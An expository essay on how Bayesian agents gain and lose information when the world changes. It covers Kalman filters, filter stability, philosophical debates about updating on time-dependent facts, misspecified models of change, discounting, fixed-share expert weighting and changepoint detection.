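In the long run, the variance is 1.548 before each reading and 0.608 after it. The agent gains 0.67 bits from each reading and loses the same amount each time the state changes. The gains and losses balance because an agent that already knows a lot learns less from another reading and loses more when the state changes. If the agent started with more than 2.04 bits, the changes would remove more than the readings supplied until it returned to that level.

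According to the review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a physical system in a steady state also gains information through its own responses as fast as it loses information through changes in its environment.

Old readings also have less and less influence on the agent's estimate. In the steady state, each new estimate is 0.373 times the previous estimate plus 0.608 times the new reading. A reading from five steps ago therefore has less than 1% of the weight of the latest one. The agent doesn't need to decide how fast to discount old evidence, because the right rate follows from its model of the change. (Designers who don't have such a model sometimes set the rate by hand, with a number called a forgetting factor.)

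### The present state and the whole trajectory

After a thousand readings, the agent has gained 676 bits in total, but its memory contains only 2.04 bits about the present state. The 676 bits are about the whole trajectory, the sequence of states from the beginning until now. An agent that keeps a belief about the trajectory loses none of them, which is consistent with the proof that a Bayesian update never loses information.

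In the example with the randomly flipping switch, the agent gave "on" a probability of 0.8 before the change. It can assign a probability to each pair of positions:

| Position before | Position after | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.72 |
| on | off | 0.08 |
| off | on | 0.02 |
| off | off | 0.18 |

Adding the two rows in which the switch is now on gives 0.74, the usual belief about the present. Adding the two in which it was on before gives 0.80, the belief from before the change. The change has made the table longer, but it has not altered what the agent believes about the earlier position. In general, adding a new state to the end of a trajectory can't reduce the information that a memory contains about the trajectory:

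I(W₀, …, Wₜ₊₁; Mₜ) ≥ I(W₀, …, Wₜ; Mₜ)

An agent can assign a probability to every possible trajectory of the world at the start and then only condition on what it observes. It then needs no separate prediction step to account for beliefs going out of date. This bears on philosophers' debate about whether changing facts need their own rule for updating beliefs.

Such an agent can also learn about the past from later readings. If the second reading is "off", the agent multiplies each row by the chance of that reading and rescales. It concludes that the switch was probably on before the change (probability 0.584) and is probably off now (probability 0.416 of being on). An agent that had stored only the 0.416 could not recover the probability that the switch was on before the change.

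In *Information and Entropy Flow in the Kalman-Bucy Filter*, Mitter and Newton track information in the continuous-time Kalman filter. They distinguish the information the observations have supplied so far, the information the filter stores about the present state, and the information it has dissipated, which is the supplied information minus the stored information. They prove that all the supplied information can be used to estimate the whole path of the state. To estimate only the path since some time s, all of it can be used except what the filter had dissipated by time s, which helps only in estimating states before s.

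They argue that an efficient filter should dissipate information at exactly this rate, because a filter that dissipated less would retain more information than estimating the future requires. *Entropy Production and Information Flow for Markov Diffusions with Filtering* (2017) extends their analysis to nonlinear filters and to cases where the observations control the state.

Keeping a belief about the whole trajectory takes a lot of computation, since the number of possible trajectories of one switch doubles at every step. An agent doesn't need such a belief to predict what will happen next, because the present world state already contains everything about the past that matters for the prediction. It needs a belief about the past only if somebody wants to know about the past itself, for example when an investigator asks whether a valve was open at noon.

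### Slow variables

Evidence about slowly changing parts of the world stays useful for longer. Suppose the agent reads two switches and gains 0.278 bits of information about each. One switch has a 10% chance of flipping at each step, and the other has a 0.1% chance. After ten steps without another reading, the agent has 0.003 bits about the first and 0.266 bits about the second.

In poker, the order of the deck changes after every hand, but an opponent's character may stay the same for years. A player learns about both from the same events. royf notes that a large bet suggests either a strong hand or a reckless player, and the showdown then shows which is more likely. Suppose that reckless players are four times as likely as cautious ones to bet heavily on a weak hand, and that the player initially considers the two types equally likely. If the opponent bets heavily and turns out to have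 a weak hand, the probability that he is reckless rises from 0.5 to 0.8. That probability is still 0.8 after the next shuffle, although what the player learned about the cards no longer applies.

The player can learn this only if his beliefs about the cards and the opponent are connected. Before the showdown, he must already believe that if the opponent's hand is weak, the opponent is probably reckless. If he held the two beliefs separately, he couldn't infer anything about the opponent from the cards. And if the opponent's cards are shuffled back into the deck unseen, the player loses the chance to find out which explanation was right.

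royf sums up his advice as "update on it and then forget it", but he warns against confusing what is past with what is present and hidden. The opponent's character is hidden, and it is part of the present. A commenter on his post, Shmi, asked what happens to an agent that throws away the discarded cards and later finds that it was wrong about the deck. royf replied that people, unlike a perfect agent, need the original data because they update poorly.

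### How old errors fade

When a change makes old evidence out of date, it can also reduce the effect of old mistakes. In the Kalman example, suppose two agents have the same model and see the same readings, but start with estimates 10 units apart. Suppose also that their uncertainty has already settled to the same level. Each new estimate gives the previous one a weight of only 0.373, so the gap shrinks to 0.07 units after five readings.

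Researchers call a filter stable if, in the long run, it gives the same beliefs whatever the prior. McDonald and Yüksel (2018), in *Converse Results on Filter Stability Criteria and Stochastic Non-Linear Observability*, describe two ways this can happen. The world may change in a way that erases the effect of its initial state, or the observations may contain enough information to correct a wrong prior. In the Kalman example, the gap shrinks mostly because of the readings. Without them, it would shrink by only 5% at each step and would still be 7.7 units after five steps.

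Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, prove that random change alone can make errors in an agent's probabilities fade at a steady rate. They measure an error by relative entropy, which is the average extra surprise from using the wrong probabilities instead of the right ones. How fast it shrinks depends on how much the possible futures of different states overlap. For example, a switch might stay as it is with probability 0.9 at each step and flip with probability 0.1. The overlap between its two states is the sum, over the outcomes on and off, of the smaller of the two states' probabilities for that outcome, which is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Boyen and Koller call the overlap γ, using the pair with the least overlap when there are more than two states. They show that each change multiplies the relative entropy by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.8 for the switch.

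For example, suppose the right probability of "on" is 0.8 and a mistaken agent assigns it 0.3. The error is 0.77 bits. After the change, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.34, and the error is 0.48 bits, while the theorem guarantees only that it will be at most 0.62. The next reading lowers it to 0.31 bits on average. Boyen and Koller note that conditioning never increases this kind of error on average, so later readings can't undo the improvement in the long run.

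A computer can track a system that is too large for exact beliefs by replacing its belief with a simpler approximation at every step, without the total error growing indefinitely. For example, if each approximation adds at most ε to the error, and each change in the system leaves at most 0.8 of the existing error, the total can't exceed ε × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5ε, however long the process runs.

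The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for variables that change slowly. For the switch with a 0.1% chance of flipping, γ is only 0.002, and the bound on the error takes about 350 steps to halve. For a switch that never moves, γ is zero and the theorem guarantees no improvement. When a variable changes slowly, old evidence about it stays useful for longer, but old mistakes also last longer unless new observations correct them.

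Even in a world that never changes, observations can bring agents with different starting beliefs close to agreement. Suppose the switch is fixed in the "on" position, and two agents start with probabilities for "on" of 0.99 and 0.01. Every correct reading multiplies the odds of "on" by four, and every wrong one divides them by four. Once the correct readings outnumber the wrong ones by ten, which takes about 17 readings on average, both agents give "on" a probability above 0.999. This works only if both agents start with a nonzero probability for the truth.

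van Handel (2007), in *Observability and nonlinear filtering*, gives a general condition. He calls a model observable if any two different beliefs about the initial state lead to different probabilities for the observations. The argument builds on a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, who showed that two people who see the same events will eventually make the same predictions, provided the mistaken one never ruled out anything that could really happen. If two agents agree in all their predictions of future observations, and different beliefs about the state would imply different predictions, they must also agree about the state.

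van Handel's proof mainly covers worlds whose states stay within bounds. van Handel (2008), in *Uniform observability of hidden Markov models and filter stability for unstable signals*, shows that observability may not be enough when the state can drift away without limit. A stronger version of the condition is enough, and it holds for observable systems of the Kalman type.

Chigansky and Liptser, in *Stability of nonlinear filters in nonmixing case*, point out that a filter can be unstable even when the world keeps changing at random and eventually loses all trace of its initial state. For example, a dial has positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 in a circle. At each step the pointer stays where it is or moves one place clockwise, with equal probability. A perfect sensor reports only whether the pointer's position is odd or even. Two agents know that the pointer started at 0 or 2, but one gives 0 a probability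 of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1.

Without the sensor, both agents would soon think all four positions about equally probable. With the sensor, they detect every move, because each move switches the report between odd and even. They can therefore follow the pointer exactly from either starting point, but they never learn which starting point is right. The first agent will always give 0.9 to the position that follows from a start at 0, and the second will always give it 0.1. McDonald and Yüksel mention an earlier result that the relative entropy between a correct filter and one that starts from a wrong prior never rises on average; on the dial, it stays constant.

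If the sensor sometimes made mistakes, the agents would lose track of some of the moves, and their disagreement would fade. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) accordingly lists sufficiently noisy observations, alongside random change, as a source of stability. A similar trade-off appears in a condition from later work by McDonald and Yüksel, which *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) restates. A filter is stable if

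(1 − κ_P)(2 − κ_Φ) < 1

where κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap, as γ does, and κ_Φ measures the same overlap for the sensor readings. More noise in the sensor means more overlap, which makes the condition easier to meet. For the switch with a 10% chance of flipping, κ_P is 0.2 and κ_Φ is 0.4, so the product is 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 and the switch fails the test. Boyen and Koller's theorem shows that the filter is stable anyway. The condition is sufficient for stability, and failing it proves nothing.

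Stability lets an agent use much less memory. If the influence of old observations shrinks by a constant factor at every step, an agent can choose its actions from a window of recent observations and ignore the rest. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* uses this shrinkage to bound how much performance the agent loses by ignoring older observations. The window has to be long enough to track the slowest-changing variable that matters. In poker, the current hand is enough to track the deck, but a player has to remember earlier hands to know how a familiar opponent plays.

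## Can beliefs be revised by conditioning alone when facts change with time?

Ann looks out of the window at noon, sees rain and becomes certain that it is raining. If she can change her beliefs only by conditioning, she can never give up that certainty. If she looks out again at one o'clock and sees a dry street, conditioning gives her no answer, because she gave "it is not raining" a probability of zero and would have to divide by zero. If she keeps the curtains closed, she gets no new evidence, so a week later she is still certain that it is raining.

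The claim "it is raining now" can be true at noon and false at one. A dated claim, such as "it rains at noon on Tuesday", stays true if it is ever true, so an agent with probabilities for whole trajectories of the world can handle such claims by conditioning alone. But someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know about the weather now. To work that out from dated claims, they have to know what time it is, and "it is noon" goes out of date too. A clock is usually enough, but someone who wakes from a nap in a dark room may have no idea of the hour. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that a rule for updating beliefs about the present should turn a belief that it is Sunday into a belief that it is Monday as time passes.

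### Shifting and then conditioning

Philosophers usually follow David Lewis in modeling beliefs about facts that change with time. Each possibility is a complete history of the world, with a mark showing where and when the believer is. Schwarz (2012), in *Changing minds in a changing world*, defends a rule in which the believer first moves the mark in every possibility forward to the next point where information arrives, and then conditions on that information.

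Suppose Ann is certain at noon that it is raining, and thinks the rain will last until one o'clock with probability 0.8. She assigns 0.8 to the histories with rain at both times and 0.2 to those in which it has stopped by one, with the mark at noon in all of them. Shifting moves the mark to one o'clock. Her probability that it is raining now drops from 1 to 0.8, but she stays certain that it was raining at noon. She then notices that the roof is silent. If the roof is silent 30% of the time when it rains and 90% of the time when it doesn't, conditioning lowers her probability of rain to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18) ≈ 0.57.

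The prediction step would also have lowered Ann's probability from 1 to 0.8, but by moving probability from one world state to another. Shifting changes only which hour counts as the present and keeps the probability of every history the same. The results agree because Ann's probabilities for the histories already include the model of change.

Shifting can also deal with an agent that has lost track of time. Suppose Ann dozes off at noon and will wake after either one hour or two, with equal probability, and that a dry hour is followed by a rainy one with probability 0.1. She next receives information when she wakes, so she moves the mark by one hour in half of the possibilities and by two in the other half. The probability of rain is 0.8 after one hour and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66 after two, so her probability of rain should be 0.73 when she wakes, before she hears or sees anything.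 In royf's cycle everybody knows how many steps have passed, so a designer who wanted the same result there would have to make the hour part of the hidden world state.

In 2010, Christopher Meacham published the same rule as Schwarz. According to Schwarz's *Dynamic rationality*, the rule keeps the properties that made conditioning attractive. Under the usual idealised conditions, it has higher expected accuracy than any other rule, and only agents who follow it are safe from bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss.

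### Revision and update in logic

Computer scientists working on databases faced the same problem without probabilities. A knowledge base is a set of sentences that a program treats as true, and the program needs a rule for adding a new sentence that may contradict the old ones. In the 1980s, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out postulates that they thought any reasonable revision of beliefs should satisfy. *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1991) argues that these postulates suit new information about a world that has stayed the same, and that information about a change in the world needs different postulates.

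In their example, either a book or a magazine is on the floor, but not both. If the program learns that the book is on the floor, and nobody has moved anything, it should conclude that the magazine isn't. But suppose a robot puts the book on the floor. The magazine may have been lying there already, so the program should now leave open whether it is there.

Katsuno and Mendelzon call learning about an unchanged world "revision" and learning about a change "update". Schwarz notes in *How to change one's mind* that Bayesians often use "update" for conditioning instead. royf uses the word this way. His update step corresponds to Katsuno and Mendelzon's revision, and his prediction step corresponds to their update.

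When some of the old possibilities fit the new sentence, revision keeps those and drops the rest. Update works out what each old possibility would have become. If only the book was on the floor, the robot's action changes nothing, and if only the magazine was there, both are on the floor now. The prediction formula also treats each state separately, but it gives each outcome a probability, whereas Katsuno and Mendelzon select the outcomes that differ least from the old state.

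An agent that uses probabilities doesn't have to know whether an observation reveals an old fact or a recent change. Suppose it assigns 0.5 to only the book being on the floor and 0.5 to only the magazine being there, and thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody has since put the book on the floor. After the prediction step, its probabilities are 0.5 for only the book, 0.4 for only the magazine and 0.1 for both. It then sees the book on the floor. Conditioning removes the 0.4, and the probability that the magazine is there too becomes 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. Revision would have made it 0. If the chance that somebody had put the book there were 100% instead of 20%, it would have been 0.5.

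### Present evidence and past beliefs

Shifting and the prediction step both start from the agent's earlier beliefs. Schwarz reports in *Dynamic rationality* that he and Meacham don't seem to have convinced anyone. He concluded from discussions that this is because most philosophers reject every rule that ties present beliefs directly to past ones. They think that beliefs should fit a person's present evidence, and that past beliefs matter only as part of that evidence.

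Brian Hedden defends this view in detail in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He thinks that people have no special duty to agree with their earlier selves. Such a duty might seem to explain why a physicist who switches between four interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day, without any new evidence, looks irrational, while a conference where different physicists hold different interpretations does not. Hedden's explanation is that a given body of evidence supports exactly one set of beliefs, so the physicists at the conference may disagree only because their evidence differs. Sarah Moss uses the name "time-slice epistemology" for this general approach, on which a person's rationality at a time depends entirely on their state of mind at that time.

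In place of conditioning, Hedden proposes the rule

belief in H at time t = P(H | Eₜ)

where Eₜ is the person's total evidence at t and P is the one rational prior. He notes that Meacham proposed a close relative of this rule in 2008, before he arrived at shifting. A person who follows the rule goes back to the prior each time, so an earlier certainty can't trap them. At one o'clock Ann's evidence is that she remembers rain at noon, that the clock shows one and that the street is dry, and the prior makes it very likely that the rain has stopped. As long as evidence only accumulates, the rule gives the same results as ordinary conditioning, because conditioning on E₁ and then on E₂ is the same as conditioning on both at once. The two rules part when a person loses evidence.

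People often lose evidence by forgetting. Someone who had cereal this morning is certain of it today but won't remember it in ten years. Conditioning requires them to stay certain, since they will have learned nothing that counts against it, and Hedden calls this crazy. He also objects that conditioning only relates the beliefs of the same person at different times. If a teleporter destroys a woman in New York and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco, philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is her. Hedden argues that we can work out what the duplicates should believe without settling this, because their present evidence is enough.

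Hedden's rule requires a uniquely rational prior, and he concedes that every attempt to identify one using formal principles has failed. *Taking risks and picking posteriors*, a 2020 blog post, describes a looser version as the standard account in Bayesian epistemology. On one of its two readings, a person's beliefs are rational if someone with the same evidence could reach them by starting from some rational prior and updating in some rational way, regardless of what the person believed in the past.

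Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that belief should sometimes depart from present evidence. In his main case, a scientist spends a week building a duplicate of her own brain in a vat. On Monday she is confident that she isn't a brain in a vat. On Friday she switches the duplicate on, and from then on two minds have the same experiences and apparent memories. If her evidence can't distinguish between minds that are alike on the inside, and favours neither, it now supports a probability of about 0.5 that she is the brain in the vat. Schwarz thinks she should stay as confident as she was on Monday.

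His first reason is that nothing she learned during the week is relevant to the question. She already knew on Monday that there would be a duplicate on Friday, and knowing this didn't make her doubt who she was. He thinks expected news shouldn't change anyone's mind. If she becomes unsure anyway, she also stops being sure that she was ever a child or went to school, so her beliefs become less accurate in a way she could have foreseen.

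She could lose money too, in a version of the case that duplicates her whole body. On Monday she pays $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if she once went to school. On Saturday, when she thinks there is only an even chance that she did, she sells it back for $0.60. She has lost $0.30, and each deal looked good to her at the time. (Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.)

Schwarz's last argument is that people could manipulate their evidence to believe what they like. Suppose someone finds a lump in their neck that may be cancer. They have a machine make 100 copies of them, identical to them except that each copy's lump is certainly a harmless cyst. Afterwards, at least 100 of the 101 people with these memories have a harmless cyst, so anyone who follows present evidence will be at least 99% confident that their own lump is harmless, even though the machine did not change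 the original lump.

Hedden had already answered the general form of the betting argument. He compares a person's earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. Two people can get into this position without either being irrational, and Hedden thinks that two stages of one person can too. Assuming otherwise presupposes that a person must agree with their earlier self, which is the point in dispute. His reply is consistent, but Schwarz can answer that the scientist's only aim is to be richer on Saturday, and that an ideally rational person wouldn't knowingly make trades that guarantee a loss. Rachael Briggs argues that bets made at different times are not suspect in themselves, and that the test is whether a Dutch book reveals an incoherence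 in someone's beliefs.

The accuracy argument depends on whose accuracy counts. If the scientist and the duplicate both stay confident that they are the original, their squared errors are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. If both give it a probability of 0.5, each has an error of 0.25. Relying on present evidence therefore gives a lower average error across the pair, but the scientist herself does better by staying confident. Schwarz counts only her accuracy because he doesn't regard the duplicate as a later stage of the same person, though he admits in a note that this isn't obvious.

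The same question arises when nobody loses any evidence. In another of Schwarz's cases, a woman and her friend Pedro go to sleep, and someone tosses a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. If it lands heads, a machine splits Pedro into 99 copies. If it lands tails, the machine splits her instead. The hundred resulting people wake up in identical rooms. When the woman wakes, she can tell that she isn't Pedro. Only 1 of the 100 people is not a Pedro if the coin landed heads, while 99 are not if it landed tails. Since 0.99 × 0.01 equals 0.01 × 0.99, Bayes' theorem implies that her evidence supports heads with a probability of 0.5. Schwarz says that she should keep the probability of 0.99 she gave heads before falling asleep, since she knew that she would wake up in such a room whatever happened.

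In a hundred runs of this experiment, the coin would land heads about 99 times, leaving one of her each time, and tails about once, leaving 99 of her. The probability of heads is therefore 0.99 as a proportion of runs and 0.5 as a proportion of the people who wake up. Schwarz concedes that it isn't clear how to count her winnings and losses after tails. Until somebody settles that, this case can't be used to choose between the two views.

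### What counts as evidence

Schwarz has a simpler argument in his talk *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*. Two robots collect tennis balls and put them into baskets. Both have sensors and a register for the positions of balls and baskets. One robot, the Conservative, keeps each entry until it finds evidence against that entry. The other, the Cartesian, rewrites the whole register at every moment from what its sensors detect. The Conservative works better, because the Cartesian loses a basket's position when it turns away from the basket.

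A commenter asked why the contents of the register don't count as present evidence. This is a good objection, since nobody who ties belief to present evidence means only what the senses deliver at this instant, and Hedden explicitly includes a person's memories. If the register counts, the best probabilities for a robot whose register shows a basket in the corner are those conditional on the register showing it. For a Bayesian agent whose memory is its belief, conditioning on that memory leaves its beliefs unchanged, because something it would believe to degree 0.8 is true in 80% of the situations in which it would have that belief.

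Schwarz can still reply that the register is useful only because the robot has a rule for preserving its contents, and that this rule concerns change over time. He makes a similar point with an example in which somebody puts two apples into an empty box and then takes one out. An onlooker should believe that one is left, and can do so only by carrying the first fact forward. One motive for the opposing view is that people can't always consult what they used to believe, for example when they have forgotten that yew berries are poisonous. Schwarz answers that conditioning describes how a belief should develop, and doesn't require the later self to look up the old belief and revise it. Similarly, royf's inference policy q describes how one memory state leads to the next.

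This also answers Hedden's point about forgetting, though only for ideal agents. Schwarz holds that an ideally rational agent never forgets, but that people, who have limited memories, may be right to discard information they are unlikely to need.

### Two roads to Shangri-La

Frank Arntzenius published the hardest case for conditioning in 2003. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to choose a traveller's route. If it lands heads, he goes by the mountains and keeps his memories. If tails, he goes by the sea, and as he enters Shangri-La the guardians replace his memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. He knows these rules in advance. The coin lands heads, and he goes by the mountains.

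On the road, the traveller is certain that he is in the mountains. When he arrives, nobody alters his memory and he learns nothing unexpected, so conditioning leaves him certain that he came through the mountains. Arntzenius argues that his probability for this should go back to 0.5, because he would have the same memories if he had come by the sea, and his only other evidence is that the coin was fair. Hedden agrees and takes the case as a reason to give up conditioning. In his view, the traveller no longer knows which way he came, because if he kept his belief he could easily have been wrong.

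If the guardians replace only the images of the journey and leave the traveller's degrees of belief alone, someone who came by the sea can remain certain that he did. He knew that he would have mountain memories either way, so they are not evidence that he came by the mountains. A traveller who keeps his earlier belief is then right whichever road he took.

In a harsher version, the guardians also overwrite the belief, so that every traveller enters in the same state. On the road, a traveller's memory contains 1 bit of information about the coin. Inside Shangri-La it contains none, since it would be the same after heads and after tails. The mountain traveller's memory is unchanged and still correct, but mutual information is an average over both roads. This loss doesn't contradict royf's inequality, because the guardians' interference isn't a Bayesian update on an observation.

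Schwarz shows in *Shangri La Variations* that the best plan for this version depends on when the traveller makes it. Suppose he must choose one degree of belief to hold on arrival, whichever road he takes. Before the coin toss, a plan to be certain that he came by the mountains has an expected squared error of 0.5, and a plan to believe it to degree 0.5 has an error of 0.25, so he should choose the second plan. Once he is on the mountain road, the plan to be certain has an expected error of zero, so he should switch to it if he still can. He would then arrive with a true belief that his evidence at that time doesn't support, and Schwarz is willing to call that belief knowledge.

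The case for staying certain weakens as the coin makes the mountains less likely. In *What if I went by the Sea?*, another of Schwarz's posts, the coin lands tails nine times out of ten, sending the traveller by sea, and guardians implant the belief that the traveller came by the mountains just before a sea traveller enters. Over many journeys, travellers who keep the belief they enter with are always certain of the mountains, and their average squared error is 0.9. Travellers who go by present evidence give the mountains a probability of 0.1, and their average squared error is 0.09.

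Someone designing a robot for the journey has to choose its rule before the toss, and Schwarz then agrees with Arntzenius that the robot should arrive unsure of its route. Schwarz says that an ideal agent would keep its knowledge of the route, while a rational one would lose it, given what the guardians do to it. Hedden and Schwarz therefore recommend the same design when an agent's memory will be the same whatever happened. They still disagree about the scientist and her duplicate, since nobody has interfered with the scientist's memory and nothing prevents her from staying confident.

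## What happens when the agent's model of change is wrong?

The traveller to Shangri-La knew the guardians' rules in advance, and royf's Bayesian agent knows the true chance of every change in its world. Real agents often have to guess how their world will change, and if they guess wrong, an update can destroy information about the present.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to start on or off, and it flips at every step. A sensor reads its position correctly 80% of the time. An agent believes that the switch never moves. After the first reading, the agent's memory contains 0.28 bits of information about the switch's position. After the switch flips, the memory still contains 0.28 bits about the new position, because a reading of "on" now makes "off" more likely. The agent then takes a second reading. If both readings are "on", it gives "on" a probability of 0.94. But the switch flipped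 between the readings, so one of them must be wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. The same is true of two readings of "off". If the readings differ, in either order, the agent gives each position a probability of 0.5. Its memory therefore contains no information about the switch's position after the second reading.

The agent calculates that its information has risen from 0.28 bits to 0.46, but only an agent that knew about the flipping would have made that gain. The proof that an update never loses information averages over the changes and readings that the agent's model predicts. An agent with a wrong model can therefore use the same proof and always conclude that it is about to learn something. Accordingly, in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) give an agent a subjective model in which the environment changes abruptly with a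 fixed probability at each step, without assuming that the environment behaves this way.

### A coin whose bias changes

A learner tosses a coin of unknown bias and initially treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It uses a static model, which assumes the bias never changes. The first 100 tosses show 90 heads. Somebody then swaps the coin for one that lands heads 10% of the time, and the next 20 tosses show 2 heads.

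After h heads and t tails, the learner's estimate is (h + 1) / (h + t + 2). With 92 heads and 28 tails, the estimate is 93/122, or 0.76. The posterior standard deviation is 0.04, so the new coin's true probability of heads, 0.1, lies 17 standard deviations away. The estimate would fall to 0.20 only after about 700 tosses of the new coin.

Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022), in *BAM*, attribute this kind of failure to a theorem that, on average, more data never increase the variance of a Bayesian's belief. They write that this holds whatever the actual distribution of the data, which is too strong, because the theorem averages over the data the learner expects. In the coin example, for instance, the belief's standard deviation rises from 0.031 to 0.038 over the last 20 tosses. Their warning applies fully to models that use bell curves of known width, where every reading narrows the belief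 whatever its value. A learner that uses such a model and assumes nothing changes becomes surer of an obsolete estimate even as the readings contradict it, and each new reading moves the estimate less.

### Discounting old evidence

The simplest remedy is to give old evidence less weight. Before adding each new toss, the learner multiplies its counts of heads and tails by 0.9. *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026) gives the resulting weights for any discount factor β. In the long run, the old evidence has a weight of β / (1 − β) and the new observation has a weight of 1, for a total of 1 / (1 − β). With β = 0.9, the old evidence has a weight of 9 and the total is 10, so the learner never has more than about ten tosses' worth of evidence.

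By the time of the swap, the agent's counts are about 9 heads and 1 tail. Twenty more rounds of discounting multiply these by 0.12, leaving 1.1 heads and 0.1 tails, while the new tosses add about 0.9 heads and 7.9 tails. The estimate is therefore 2.0 / 10 = 0.20. It depends on the order of the tosses, ranging from 0.14 if the two heads came first to 0.30 if they came last.

This calculation also discounts the prior, which counts as one head and one tail at the start. A learner can instead discount only the tosses and keep its prior at full strength, as a method in *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks* (2023) does. Its estimate would then be 0.25.

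Discounting makes the learner less accurate when nothing changes. For a coin with a constant 90% chance of heads, the learner's estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.07, as if it had seen only 19 tosses. The static learner's error is about 0.03 after 100 tosses and continues to shrink. A designer therefore needs a reason to choose a discount factor of 0.9. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026) interprets the discount factor as the share of information (precision, or 1 divided by the variance) that survives from one step to the next. If the quantity follows a random walk, this share is the square of the correlation between neighbouring values, so a correlation of 0.95 from earlier studies would suggest a factor of about 0.9. The paper recommends choosing a slightly lower factor than the data imply, to keep the model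 flexible.

### When discounting is the same as conditioning

A random walk is a quantity that takes an independent random step each time. A Kalman filter with this model adds the variance of the step, Q, to the variance V of its belief. Discounting by β divides V by β. The two give the same result if

Q = V × (1/β − 1)

*Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) uses this correspondence to interpret discounting, and *The Extended Kalman Filter is a Natural Gradient Descent in Trajectory Space* (2019) describes a "fading-memory" filter that works this way. But the formula makes the size of the world's steps depend on V, the agent's own uncertainty. An agent that knew the state exactly would have V = 0, so discounting would leave it certain forever, even if the state kept taking random steps that should make it unsure.

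Discounting therefore matches the random-walk model exactly only in the long run, while readings arrive steadily. If the sensor's noise has variance 1 and β is 0.9, V settles at 0.1 after each reading, and discounting then adds 0.011 to it at every step. A Kalman filter for a random walk with Q = 0.011 settles at the same values. Early on, when V might be 10, discounting adds 1.11 but the random walk still adds 0.011. If the sensor fails after V has settled, 20 steps without a reading raise V to 0.82 under discounting and to 0.32 under the random-walk model.

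An agent can discount old readings without assuming that the world changes. *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks* shows that, for a fixed quantity and bell-curve noise, discounting amounts to treating older readings as noisier. With β = 0.9, a reading from ten steps ago gets 2.9 times its original noise variance. This model is odd because it assigns the same reading a different amount of noise each time the agent updates its estimate. Continuing change is a more natural reason for old evidence to fade. *On-Line Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2018) points out that a Kalman filter without random steps in its model can reduce to a Bayesian estimate of a fixed average. The influence of a wrong starting guess then shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of readings, rather than exponentially.

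One kind of forgetting matches a fixed model of change exactly. *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes "back-to-prior" forgetting, in which the agent blends its belief with its prior at every step. The belief's variance V becomes λV + (1 − λ)S, where S is the prior's variance. An agent gets the same result by assuming that, at every step, the quantity it predicts shrinks to √λ of its value and then receives noise with variance (1 − λ)S. Back-to-prior forgetting is therefore an accurate prediction when the quantity drifts back towards its average in this way. With λ = 0.9025 and S = 10.26, the quantity shrinks to 0.95 of its value and the noise has variance 1, which gives the Kalman filter whose gains and losses balanced at 0.67 bits per step.

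### Sharing weight among experts

Suppose several forecasters, or "experts", each give a probability for the next toss. A Bayesian learner multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to the actual result, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth added a second step, in which every expert gives up a fraction of its weight to the other experts. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) uses a slightly different version, in which every expert gives up a fraction α and all k experts, including the one that gave it up, can share the proceeds equally:

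new weightᵢ = (1 − α) · weightᵢ + α/k

Herbster and Warmuth's method, called fixed share, is exact Bayesian inference in a model where the best expert can change, although it looks like deliberate forgetting because it takes weight from the experts with the best records. In this model, the best expert at each step is a hidden fact about the world. With probability 1 − α it stays the same, and with probability α it is redrawn uniformly at random from all k experts, possibly giving the same one. Under the prediction formula, expert i then keeps 1 − α of its own weight and gains α/k from the random draws, since all the weights sum to 1. This matches the formula above for any weights. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* gives this result in general terms. Setting α to 0 gives the static model, and setting it to 1 makes all the weights equal again after every toss.

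Suppose one expert always gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another always gives it 0.1. After the first 100 tosses, the static learner's odds are 9⁸⁰ to 1 in favour of the first expert. The learner would need about 100 tosses of the new coin to return to even odds. With α = 0.01, the second expert's weight is never below 0.005 before a toss, and three tails in a row raise it from 0.005 to 0.8.

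Fixed share also comes with a guarantee that does not require its model of the world to be true. Compare the learner's total surprise with that of the best sequence of experts, chosen in hindsight. If that sequence consists of m unbroken stretches over t tosses, the learner's prior gives it a probability of at least

(1/k)ᵐ · αᵐ⁻¹ · (1 − α)ᵗ⁻ᵐ

A Bayesian mixture assigns the data at least this prior probability times the probability that the sequence assigns them. The learner's extra surprise is therefore at most the negative logarithm of the prior probability, however the tosses fall. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) restates Herbster and Warmuth's theorem giving this bound. For the coin, with two stretches over 120 tosses, the bound is 10.4 bits. The static learner's extra surprise is about 52 bits, nearly all of it from the last 20 tosses.

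### Detecting a change

Fixed share works well here because one of the experts is right about the new coin. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, assume instead that the data come in runs, each with properties unrelated to those of the last. For every possible length of the current run, the agent keeps a probability and a summary of the data since that run would have begun, such as the counts of heads and tails. At each step, the run either grows by one or ends, and in the simplest version it ends with a fixed probability.

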